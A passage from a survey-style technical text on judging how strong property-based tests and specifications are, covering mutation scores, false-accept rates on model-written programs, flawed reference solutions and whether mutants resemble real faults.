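where f is the original function and mut is an operation meant to make the output violate the property. In their example, GPT-4 wrote a mutant of `numpy.cumsum` that reverses the list of running totals, to violate the property that the totals never decrease. To kill it, a test must check the order of the totals and generate arrays with more than one element. (The property holds only if none of the inputs are negative, so language models can also go wrong when they choose what to mutate.)

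Damaging the output yields fewer equivalent mutants, because many of them come from code changes that never affect the result. Some can still occur, since reversing a list that reads the same in both directions changes nothing. Output faults also include programs that FitSpec cannot generate, such as one that sorts a list and then appends the largest value.

But mut receives only the correct output, so two inputs with the same correct answer always get the same wrong answer. A sorting program that fails only on lists already in order can't be written this way, because it sorts the same elements correctly when they start in a different order.

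Vikram and colleagues compute two numbers from these mutants. The property mutation score is the percentage of property mutants that a test kills. Property coverage is the percentage of documented properties for which it kills at least one mutant. Suppose a function has two documented properties with five mutants each. A test that kills all five mutants of the first property and none of the second has a score and coverage of 50%. A test that kills one mutant of each has a score of 20% and coverage of 100%. Coverage therefore shows how many of the properties a test checks at all, and the score shows how thoroughly it checks them. Neither number accounts for properties missing from the list.

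In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) test specifications directly on wrong outputs, without using an altered program. They asked three language models to solve 2,494 programming problems, ran the solutions on validated inputs, and kept every output that differed from the recorded answer. This gave an average of 67.8 wrong outputs per problem. A specification counts as complete only if it rejects every wrong output for its problem.

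These faults come from real attempts at the task, which partly addresses the worry that mutants are artificial. But comparing outputs with a recorded answer is valid only if each input has just one right output. In one of the benchmark's examples, the task is to find the positions of two numbers with a given sum, and the wording allows either order.

### The fewest properties that catch every mutant

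A tester with a table of mutants and properties can also work out which properties are worth keeping. FitSpec does this by examining every subset, which is easy with five properties but means more than a trillion subsets with 40. In *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the problem for metamorphic relations, which are properties that link several runs of a program. For example, a sine program should give the same result for x and for π − x. Such relations are useful for scientific simulations, where often nobody knows the right answer for even one input.

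The task is to find the smallest set of relations that together expose every mutant. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

A greedy method repeatedly picks the relation that exposes the most mutants not yet exposed. Suppose relation A exposes mutants 1, 2 and 3, relation B exposes 4, 5 and 6, and relation C exposes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks C first, then A and B to expose mutants 1 and 6, although A and B alone expose all six. For q mutants, it picks at most 1 + ln q times the minimum number of relations, which is about 5.6 times for 100 mutants. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a substantially better ratio.

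Those bounds are classical. The main result of Li and colleagues concerns a shortcut in which the tester sorts the mutants into classes of fault and keeps one representative of each class. They prove that this preserves completeness, whichever relations the tester then picks, if and only if each mutant has some representative such that every relation that exposes the representative also exposes the mutant.

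Suppose the only representative is a mutant that relation r1 alone exposes. Any set of relations that catches it must include r1, so the set also catches a second mutant that both r1 and r2 expose. It can miss a third mutant that only r3 exposes. If a class contains 50 mutants and a different relation exposes each one, catching the representative takes one relation and catching the full class takes 50.

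Li and colleagues checked the condition in ten cases with explicit fault classes, and it held in two. They picked the cases to illustrate both outcomes, so the proportion doesn't generalize. In one case, mutants from nine fault classes required a minimum of 19 relations, whereas nine representatives could never require more than nine.

"Complete" here means only that the set catches every tested mutant that at least one candidate relation can catch. Each mutant contains a single fault, and mutants that no candidate relation exposes do not count. In tests on OpenMC, a program that simulates particle transport, four relations caught every mutant that any candidate could catch, but one mutant escaped all the candidates. Li and colleagues report that mutant separately, which a score of 100% alone would have hidden.

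### Mutants of verified programs

Mutation analysis works on formal specifications too, with a verifier in place of the tests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) alters programs written in Dafny and uses Dafny's verifier to check whether each altered program still satisfies the original contract. If one does, the contract may be too weak. Of the tool's 40 kinds of alteration, 30 come from tools for other languages and ten are derived from corrections that Dafny programmers had made to their own code.

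Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 programs and obtained 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, excluding invalid mutants and those on which the verifier timed out. Pooling the mutants of all programs instead of averaging over programs gives about 72%, so even the overall figure depends on how the programs are weighted.

The score may be too low or too high. Equivalent mutants lower it because they stay in the denominator. Some mutants raise it because they count as killed when the change broke the proof, for instance the proof that a loop ends, even though the contract doesn't rule out the mutant's behavior.

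Amaral and colleagues inspected by hand 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files to find out why they had survived, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 revealed weaknesses in specifications, and 50 remained unclear. The 77 came from only five weaknesses, and strengthening the five specifications killed all 77.

One of the five programs returns the elements that two arrays have in common. Its contract required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every shared element to be in the result. An altered program that always returned an empty list therefore passed. Another contract, for insertion into a search tree, did not require the new value to be in the tree afterwards. Both are serious gaps, and the method found them in programs that a verifier had already accepted. At least three of the five were already known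 from earlier studies, which supports the diagnosis but leaves few new discoveries.

More than half of the inspected survivors were false alarms. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) deals with them by running each surviving mutant and the original on the same generated inputs. If the outputs ever differ, the contract permits two answers to one input, and anyone can rerun the programs to confirm it. One contract in the study, for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 satisfied it, but the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

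The study covered 3,910 methods, of which 3,323 had contracts that permit more than one output for some input. The tool demonstrated this automatically for 3,055 of them, or 91.9%. (If a task has several right answers, such a contract may be exactly what the task calls for.)

In a sample of 491 methods, mutants exposed weak contracts in 404. The crudest alteration, replacing a method's entire body with a default output such as 0, was the most productive. It exposed 73% of the 404 with only 0.6% of all the mutants. Silva and colleagues then treated the choice of alterations as a set-cover problem and found 12 kinds that together exposed all 404 weak contracts with less than a quarter of the mutants. On the benchmark methods not used to choose them, the same 12 exposed 91.6% of the weak contracts.

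To show that a contract is strong, Silva and colleagues call the method twice on the same input and have Dafny try to prove, from the contract alone, that the two outputs are equal.

The tool falls back on the mutation score when it finds neither a proof nor a pair of differing outputs, which happened for 324 methods. Silva and colleagues later settled these by other means. Of the 72 strong contracts among them, 61 scored below 100% because equivalent mutants had survived. Of the 252 weak ones, 21 scored 100% because the verifier had accepted none of their mutants. These were the hardest cases in the collection, so the score would probably do better on ordinary contracts. A cut-off of 83% would have separated strong from weak far better than 100% did, but Silva and colleagues could find it only because they already knew which contracts were strong.

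## The view that strength shows in the programs that pass

Suppose a language model writes 50 programs for a task and a property suite accepts six of them. Anyone who uses one of the six wants to know how likely it is to be correct. A mutation score is only indirect evidence of this, because it measures how many tool-inserted faults the suite catches, and the model may make different mistakes. A more direct method is to collect programs the model wrote, run the suite on them, and compare the programs with a reference solution.

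This also removes the need to set aside equivalent mutants, which is part of the work of mutation analysis. A program that behaves exactly like the reference counts as correct, however different its code.

### Four cells

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample programs for each task from the model whose work the suite is meant to check.
2. Run the suite on every program and record which ones it accepts.
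3. Compare every program, including the rejected ones, with the reference on many inputs, or run it on thorough hidden tests.
4. Count the programs in each of four cells.

With 1,000 programs, the result might look like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Rejected | 0 | 855 | 855 |

In the table, the share of programs that are right, c, is 10%. The share of right programs that the suite accepts, s, is 100%, as it must be if every property is sound. The share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, called the false-accept rate, a, is 5% (45 of 900).

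Of all the programs, a share c·s is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − c)·a is wrong but accepted. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the number the user wants:

```
share of passers that are right  =  c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·a)
```

In the example, 100 of the 145 programs that pass are right, or about 69%. If the same suite is used on a harder task, where only 1% of the programs are right, it still rejects 95% of the wrong ones. But there are now 990 wrong programs, so about 50 of them pass along with the 10 right ones, and only about 17% of the programs that pass are right. For that share to reach 90%, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

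Unsound properties can also lower the share of passing programs that are correct. If one rejects half the correct programs on the easier task, s drops to 50% and that share falls from 69% to 53%.

The table does not show how often a wrong program fails. The sorting program that swaps the counts in 18 of 27 lists goes in the same cell as one that fails on a single list. Step 3 compares outputs for each input, so a researcher can also report how often each accepted program fails, but published studies mostly report only whether a program is right or wrong.

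Real data show how much the difficulty of the task matters. He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solve problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They recorded how many programs passed the public tests printed with each problem and how many passed the hidden tests. If every program that passes the hidden tests also passes the public ones, the other two columns follow:

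| Difficulty | Pass hidden tests | Pass public tests | False-accept rate | Passers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 65.9% | 9% | 95% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 33.2% | 19% | 53% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 18.1% | 17% | 6% |

The public tests rejected about the same share of wrong programs on hard problems as on medium ones. But about half of the passing programs were correct on medium problems, compared with one in sixteen on hard ones. These are example tests, but the same arithmetic applies to properties.

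If someone samples programs until one passes the tests, that program's chance of being right is the same whether it took two attempts or two thousand. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured that chance on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each of several models, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them on the much larger test set of HumanEval+. Passing programs from weaker models failed the larger test set more often. For some models, a program that had passed the unit tests was less likely to be right than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o. The models are old, but the formula predicts the same pattern for any others, even if the false-accept rate doesn't vary between them.

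The share of passers that are right depends on both the suite and the source of programs. The false-accept rate depends less on how often the model is right, but it still depends on which mistakes the model makes. For example, the suite "in order, same symbols" accepts every wrong sorting program in the pool if they all drop duplicates, but none if they all return their input unchanged.

### How many passers to check

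A suite may still admit wrong programs even if it has accepted 30 programs and all 30 match the reference. If a share e of the programs it accepts were wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row would be (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 30 accepted programs that are all correct therefore rule out only error shares above about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such programs.

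The calculation assumes that the programs are independent. Ten programs that one model writes for one task may all contain the same misreading of it, so 300 programs spread over 30 tasks can provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones.

### Wrong programs that satisfied the properties

The most direct count of such programs comes from research on automatic repair, where a tool alters a faulty program until it passes its tests. These tools are known to produce repairs that pass the tests without fixing the program. In *PropR*, Gissurarson, Applis and colleagues (2022) asked whether properties make such repairs rarer. They collected 30 calculator programs by Haskell students, each failing at least one of 23 properties and at least one of 20 unit tests. They ran their repair tool with the unit tests alone, the properties alone, and both together.

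The tool found 228 repairs for 13 of the 30 programs. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 70 by hand. With unit tests alone, 19 of 23 repairs were wrong, or 83% (the paper reports 85%). With properties alone, 21 of 33 were wrong, and with both, 9 of 14 were wrong, each about 64%. One wrong repair turned any product containing a variable into 0. That satisfies the property that multiplying by 0 gives 0, and the random inputs for the other properties happened to give 0 as well.

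This experiment does measure what the properties miss, and they missed a lot. It is less certain that they beat the unit tests, since a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten in samples this small. Adding the unit tests to the properties brought no improvement, even though the combined suite is at least as strong as either part. This can happen because each suite led the tool to different repairs, so the three percentages don't compare the suites on the same set of repairs. A repair tool also keeps searching until something passes, so it will hit a suite's weak spots more often than a model that writes its program without running the suite.

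Gissurarson and colleagues filled in only the top row of the four-cell table. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, filled in only the "wrong" column. They had Claude 4 Sonnet write property-based tests and example-based tests for the tasks behind 16 programs known to be wrong. The property-based tests caught 11 programs and missed five, a false-accept rate of 31%, because the generators never produced the inputs that would have exposed those five. The example-based tests also caught 11, though not the same ones, and the two kinds together caught 13.

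If half of a model's programs were correct, 76% of those that passed a sound suite with that false-accept rate would be correct. But the rate comes from only 16 programs, so the true false-accept rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 56%. The pool is also unusual because people, not a model, wrote the programs, and the researchers chose them because they fail on edge cases.

Tanaka and colleagues deleted defective tests before counting, including those whose properties contradicted the task, so their result doesn't show how many correct programs the tests would have rejected. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) does examine false alarms, using tests that two systems running on Claude Opus 5 wrote for existing software, including the database PostgreSQL. The researchers examined 30 distinct failures from each system and found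 that only 30% of one system's failures and 13% of the other's pointed to real bugs. This is the base-rate problem in the table's bottom row. Mature software is mostly correct, so false alarms can outnumber real bugs even when only a few properties are unsound.

### Studies of what properties add to unit tests

Other studies measure how many programs pass unit tests but fail properties. Finding many such programs is not evidence that few wrong programs satisfy the properties.

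*From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025) used 100 problems from HumanEval and 100 from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. For each problem, two early code models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, listed properties and wrote ten solutions. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into Hypothesis tests. On MBPP, 52% of StarCoder's solutions passed all the property tests, 30% passed some of them and 18% failed. For the other three combinations of model and benchmark, between 43% and 49% of solutions passed all the tests.

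Bose compares the 52% with StarCoder's pass@10 of 58.8% (the chance that at least one of ten solutions passes the unit tests) and concludes that unit tests may overestimate correctness. The comparison is shaky because StarCoder's pass@1 (the chance that a single solution passes) was 49.1%, and compared with that figure, the properties look more lenient than the unit tests.

Even with matching units, two overall pass rates would not be enough to fill in the table. Suppose 58.8% of a set of programs pass the unit tests and 52% pass the properties. Then at least 6.8% pass the unit tests but fail the properties, which is a real gain from adding the properties. But the programs that pass the properties and fail the unit tests could be anywhere from 0% to 41% of the set. The study therefore gives a rough idea of what properties add, but not of what they miss.

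He and colleagues, whose public-test figures appear in the table of difficulties, used properties to improve programs. One copy of a model writes a program, and another writes up to five properties and a script that produces 20 further inputs. The second copy discards any property that rejects a known correct output. If the program violates a property, the first copy gets the shortest failing input and tries again, up to five times.

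For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 64.4% to 74.5%. The model failed some problems at first but could solve them with feedback from all the hidden tests. With feedback from the public tests alone, it solved 46.6% of these, and adding the properties raised this to 75.9%. A later version of the work, *PGS*, reports a bug-fix rate 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging-based methods.

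These again measure what properties add, and they do so convincingly because the hidden tests check whether the final program is right. They don't isolate what the properties miss, because when the model fails to fix a program, either the properties accepted the fault or they caught it and the model couldn't repair it.

The share of final programs that gave a wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 10.5%, while run-time errors, which include property violations, rose from 4.6% to 11.8%. So about one program in ten still gave wrong answers without setting off a property check. Some of these may have failed a public test, in which case a user would have known not to trust them.

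He and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote accurate property checks for 82.4% of easy problems, 62.8% of medium ones and 48.9% of hard ones, though it solved only 1.1% of the hard problems outright. But an accurate check can still be weak, such as one that tests only whether the output is in order, and they say it is often hard to tell whether a generated property covers a task fully or only in part.

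Properties also catch errors that unit tests miss in programs by more recent models. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues tested programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property-based test written by a language model. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private test set failed a property-based test. Passing thorough hidden tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, although some of the failures were not caused by errors in the programs.

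### Errors inherited from a reference

The main objection to all such comparisons is that they count whatever the reference does as correct. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* finds that 89.1% of the code benchmarks it surveys supply reference code, and reprints an incorrect solution from HumanEval as a warning. The 16 wrong programs that Tanaka and colleagues used were also HumanEval reference solutions, and in total, 21 of the benchmark's 164 reference solutions failed the extended tests.

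One of the 16 should check whether all the keys of a dictionary are in the same case, but it ignores keys after the second. If it served as the reference, a program that checks every key would count as wrong because its outputs would sometimes differ from the reference's. A suite that rightly accepted that program would be recorded as making a false accept, so it would look weaker than it is. A program with the same bug as the reference would count as right, and a property that caught the bug would look unsound. Holloway and colleagues checked their property failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

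A reference can also mislead without containing a bug, because it makes choices that the task leaves open. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took CodeContests, another set of contest problems, and ran its tests on the solutions it lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed, in part because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

The effect can be large in ordinary software, where task descriptions are often vague. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches that three AI tools wrote for reported bugs in Python projects. Of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human developers' patch on at least one generated test. Comparing patches only with the developers' version would have counted all of these as wrong. The researchers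 inspected 77 of them and found that only 22, or 28.6%, were certainly incorrect.

Mutation scores have the same weakness when the trusted program is wrong. In *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark for test-writing agents, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) derive the specifications, tests and mutants from existing applications, and acknowledge that all three inherit the applications' bugs and incidental behaviour. They removed obvious cases by hand, such as tests that expected a crash at a particular line of source code, but accepted the rest so that they could build 165 tasks.

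One remedy is to use several references. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong programs among 20,375 that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. A coding agent wrote difficult tests for each problem, and the expected output for each test was the one that eight accepted solutions agreed on. Slow but simple brute-force programs were used to resolve disagreements. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that every input was legal.

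This produced 729 repeatable disagreements. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of them because a wider vote among 80 accepted programs per problem agreed with the flagged program. Of those, 123 came from a single problem on which the panel of eight had been the outlier. Another 15 disagreements were only rounding differences. That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those that the official tests had accepted. Four more agents found others, bringing the total to 906, or 4.4%. This is a lower limit because all five agents may have missed other wrong programs.

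Reviewers then checked a sample of 202 findings by hand and overturned none. Xie and colleagues conclude that at most 1.87% of the findings are mistaken. Their formula is more cautious than the 3/n rule, which gives 1.5%.

A vote among programs removes the quirks of any single program, but not a mistake that most of them share. It also requires independent solutions, which contest sites have but most software projects don't.

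If there is only one reference solution, researchers can audit it instead. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) does this for a benchmark of scientific programming. The researchers ran each reference solution on its own tests and looked for wrong or unrepeatable answers, tolerances that were too tight, conventions that the task never stated, and results that depended on random numbers. They then put each fix through a second, adversarial review and redid any that the review could not confirm. In five subproblems, the expected answers changed even though the reference code was byte-for-byte identical, because the code gives different values in a modern software environment. Even an audited reference therefore needs to be checked again when its software environment changes.

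## Whether the faults tried resemble the faults that matter

A tool can produce thousands of faulty programs, so a mutation score is usually easier to obtain than the false-accept rate on programs a model wrote. This advantage matters only if the score also indicates how well the properties catch faults the tool didn't produce, as defenders of mutation scores think it does. *POSTCONDBENCH* uses mutants because a real bug usually comes with only one faulty version of the code, too few to show how tightly a specification constrains a method. It relies on a 2014 study by Just and colleagues for the claim that mutants behave like real faults. Critics answer that a mutation score measures only how well the properties catch the faults somebody chose to try.

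The two sides can mean different things when they discuss whether mutants can stand in for real faults. One question is whether a score is stable, so that another draw of mutants would give about the same number. A second is whether it ranks suites correctly, so that the suite with the higher score also catches more real faults. A third is whether the percentage itself carries over, so that a suite that kills 95% of mutants also rejects about 95% of the wrong programs a model writes.

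Choosing between two suites requires knowing only which one rejects more wrong programs, but how far to trust a passing program depends on the share of wrong programs the suite rejects. In the earlier example, one program in ten was right and the suite rejected 95% of the wrong ones, so 69% of the passing programs were right. If the suite had rejected only 70% of the wrong ones, 27% of the passing programs would have been right.

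### Drawing the mutants again

*POSTCONDBENCH* has the most thorough check of stability. Its 420 Python and Java methods have about 24 mutants each. Some come from 11 fixed rules per language, such as replacing a return value with `None`. GPT-4o-mini made the others by rewriting a single line, such as a loop header or a method call. The benchmark scores a model by how often its postconditions pass the tests and reject every mutant. GPT-5's postconditions did both 25.5% of the time.

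Removing any one rule changed the score, averaged over five models, by at most 0.4 percentage points in Python and 0.6 in Java. The researchers then ran two more tests, 50 times each. In one, they removed five of the 11 rules at random, and in the other, they removed a random half of the model-written mutants. The mean score rose by at most about 4% in relative terms. For GPT-5, it rose from 25.5% to 26.5% in both tests.

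They also varied the number of mutants. GPT-5 scored 33.1% with a tenth of them, 30.7% with a fifth, 26.2% with four fifths, and 25.9% with nine tenths. Some of this levelling off is to be expected, since a sample of nine tenths is unlikely to give a very different result from the full set. Still, more mutants of the same kinds would probably not change the score much.

Removing a whole family of mutants had a larger effect. Without the model-written mutants, GPT-5's score rose to 30.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 20.7% to 29.4%. Without the rule-based mutants, LLaMA-4's score rose from 9.4% to 12.8%. Of the GPT-5 postcondition sets that rejected every rule-based mutant, between 11% and 18% accepted at least one model-written mutant, depending on the language and on what the model had been shown.

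Sorting lists of three symbols shows why a stable score within one family of faults is weak evidence. The suite "in order, same symbols" kills 97.4% of the 702 single-input faults. If we repeatedly draw half of those faults at random, the score will nearly always fall between 96% and 99%. But the same suite accepts every program that drops duplicates and is otherwise right, so it scores zero on a pool of such programs. Resampling measures only how much the score depends on which of the 702 faults are drawn, and none of them is a program of that kind.

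Both families of faults in *POSTCONDBENCH* consist of small edits to working code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutation rules may over-represent simple arithmetic and logical bugs and under-represent mistakes in algorithms and data structures. *POSTCONDBENCH* also left out 87 of 297 sampled Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods during expert review. In about half of these cases, the specification language could not express what was needed, such as properties of iterators or concurrency, so the score leaves out some of the behaviour that is hardest to specify.

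### Whether a higher score means a better suite

Research on real faults has mostly addressed the ranking. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), Daran and Thévenod-Fosse made the first empirical comparison of mutants and real faults and found that the two produced quite similar errors and failures. Later work concluded that carefully selected mutants are a good guide to how well a suite detects real faults, and a 2014 study by Just and colleagues found that mutant detection correlates with real fault detection. But Patterson and colleagues, who studied the order in which to run tests, concluded in 2018 that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

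Suite size complicates all such correlations, because a larger suite contains more tests and so kills more mutants and finds more bugs. Mutation score and bug detection would therefore rise together even if mutants looked nothing like bugs. Papadakis and colleagues found that most of the correlation with real-bug detection could disappear when the suites compared were of equal size.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis with tests written by language models. They took 318 Java methods in which developers had fixed a bug and had 11 models write tests from the fixed code. Two models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 13 settings. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

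Across the 13 settings, the average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of bugs detected (0.86). With the number of tests held equal, the correlation was about 0.70 for suites of three or five tests and 0.83 for suites of ten. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the score as a share of only the mutants that the tests reached, the correlation fell to 0.49, which could be chance with only 13 data points.

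Within a single model the correlation was weak, so a good score on a group of methods was a poor guide to whether the suites caught the known bugs in those methods. Each model had written one suite per method from the fixed code, so this part of the analysis compares different groups of methods, not rival suites for the same method. We can therefore use an average over hundreds of tasks to identify which model writes better tests, and still get little help from it in deciding which of that model's suites to trust.

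Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, the order of the five models stays the same whichever family of mutants is left out, but GPT-5's lead over Claude shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.5 without the model-written mutants. In *TestSuiteBench*, where coding agents write tests for whole applications, Egashira and colleagues report scores of 37.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 37.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 12,130 mutants, each of these two models killed more than 200 that neither the other nor Claude Opus 5 killed, so a slightly different choice of mutants could reverse their order.

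### The level depends on who picks the faults

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) varied only whether a model could see the tests when it wrote mutants. For each of 164 HumanEval and 378 MBPP problems, a model received the task and a correct solution and had to insert one subtle bug. In one condition it also received the original tests, with instructions to write a bug they would not catch. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the original tests and failed at least one test in a much larger set.

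With the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 87.8% of the HumanEval mutants succeeded when the model had the tests and 12.2% when it did not. On MBPP the figures were 79.1% and 23.0%. The success rates for mutmut, a rule-based tool, were 4.4% and 5.7%.

The same counts yield a mutation score for the original tests. We divide the mutants they killed by all the mutants that either set of tests showed to be faulty, leaving out those that did not run properly:

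| Source of the faults | Score of the HumanEval tests | Score of the MBPP tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 3% | 1% |

Every row uses the same tests. The bottom row is low because the model was trying to evade them, so it isn't an estimate of how often the tests miss an ordinary mistake. But the faults that got through were not especially obscure. The median one failed roughly 10% to 30% of the larger test set, depending on the model.

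Kiele and colleagues kept the tests hidden from Gemini but told it which input had exposed its mutant and allowed it two more attempts. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. A score computed on faults written without feedback may therefore be far too high for a setting where a model keeps trying until something passes.

A person can take the model's place. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) tested a suite of 11 checks for the part of a chat program that rebuilds the conversation from incoming events, which may arrive late, twice or out of order. The suite passed a correct version and failed a version with six kinds of defect, which is the usual evidence that such a suite works.

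A mutant that no longer recognised repeated events then survived all 11 checks, because the program also rejects events with an old sequence number and this second safeguard caught the repeats in the test inputs. After Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, the suite caught all five of their own single-fault mutants.

They then froze the suite, recorded a cryptographic hash of it, and had an outsider specify ten new faults. The outsider knew the system and the titles of the checks but had not seen the test inputs. The frozen suite killed five of the ten.

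Three of the five survivors never behaved differently from the correct program on any test input. One of them, for example, ignored case when comparing session names, and no two names in the tests differed only in case. The fourth and fifth corrupted the program's internal state without affecting anything the checks examined. Xu and Tao predicted which missing kind of input would expose each survivor, added five inputs with the existing assertions, and caught all five survivors.

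They point out that the later score of ten out of ten came from a repair for known faults and is not a new measurement. They also decline to treat five out of ten as a detection rate, because the outsider was looking for weaknesses. But they could not have predicted the five faults missed from the perfect score on their own faults.

### Faults made by hand, and faults made to fit a test

Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Etna*, nevertheless argue for choosing faults by hand. Etna is a platform for comparing generators, and a generator may fail to expose an automatic mutant because the mutant is equivalent to the original program. Keles and colleagues therefore source their faults manually and make sure that each violates some property, so that a missed fault can be attributed to the generator.

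The faults come from earlier work on property-based testing. Those for binary search trees are from Hughes's guide, and those for red-black trees add mistakes in balancing and colouring. The faults for a security monitor weaken each check or rule in turn, which covers a defined class of mistakes more systematically than picking examples would.

This is a good argument for testing generators, but it doesn't extend to measuring the strength of properties. Etna's collection excludes wrong programs that satisfy every property, and those are exactly the programs that reveal a missing property. Any suite in Etna would therefore score 100% with a perfect generator.

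When the same person writes a suite and picks the faults to test it, the choice of faults also reflects that person's blind spots, as Canedo (2026) notes in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*. Canedo had run each check in 12 property suites for an air traffic control simulator against a hand-picked one-line fault. Of 366 automatically generated mutants, the property suites caught only three that the existing hand-written tests had missed.

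One test that missed mutants covered holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that waiting aircraft fly. A mutant lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6% but still passed, because it computed the expected width with the same faulty code. After Canedo took the expected values from published procedures instead, the test caught eight more of the module's 46 mutants. This evidence comes from one system and one developer, but faults chosen purely mechanically did expose a gap left by the faults the developer had chosen.

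Egashira and colleagues use existing tests to choose which faults to introduce. For each section of an application's specification, they pick six tests from a reference suite, and a coding agent alters the application to make each chosen test fail. They keep the three best mutants per section, and another agent refines these to fail as few other tests as possible. They then discard any mutant that passes its chosen test or fails more than 20% of the unrelated tests. Of the resulting mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test, up from 32.4% before refinement.

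Each mutant is meant to break one requirement, but the procedure also favors faults that only one particular input can trigger. One agent, asked to break a program that maps domain names to addresses, wrote a mutant that failed only for `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`, the names in the reference test. A new test of the same requirement with other names would miss this mutant, even if the test were well written. Another mutant for the same test dropped all but the first of three domains, whatever their names. Each mutant was caught only by the chosen reference test, so the selection rule treated them alike, although only the second was the kind of fault intended.

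Egashira and colleagues therefore told the agents to change the program's logic, and later removed mutants with hard-coded inputs in an audit. Some bias probably remains. Discarding faults that many tests catch lowers scores, and the reference suite scores 100% by construction. Claude Opus 5 had the best result in the study, 55.5%, but the faults were selected to be hard to catch, so its tests wouldn't necessarily miss 44.5% of the bugs in ordinary software.

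### Mutants and the mistakes of models

If the problem is that mutants look artificial, one remedy is to make them more realistic. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures realism partly by the share of mutants that couple with real bugs, which roughly means that tests that catch the mutant also catch the bug. It also uses the Ochiai coefficient, which measures the overlap between the tests that fail on the mutant and the tests that fail on the bug. The coefficient is the number of tests that fail on both, divided by the square root of the product of the number that fail on the mutant and the number that fail on the bug. If four tests fail on a mutant, nine fail on a bug and three fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5.

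*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang and Deng, 2024) found that mutants written by language models behaved more like real bugs than rule-based ones did. The rule-based methods had a real-bug detection rate of 44.15%, compared with 76.47% for the model-based methods. The model-based methods also produced more mutants that failed to compile, duplicated one another or were equivalent to the original code.

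Even a mutant that closely resembles a human bug may be a poor guide to a model's mistakes. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had five models write 233,300 programs for four benchmarks and found 73,785 faulty ones by comparing outputs with a reference solution. They excluded the 43,272 that were easy to expose and kept the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all. They then drew test suites that killed as many mutants as the full pool of model-written tests did.

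On average, those suites contained an input that triggered the fault in 32.2% of cases. Suites chosen to cover every branch that the pool covered did slightly better, at 38.9%. The tests' assertions flagged only 1% to 2% of the faults, mainly because their expected answers were wrong. When models rewrote those answers from the task description without seeing the faulty code, detection improved by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

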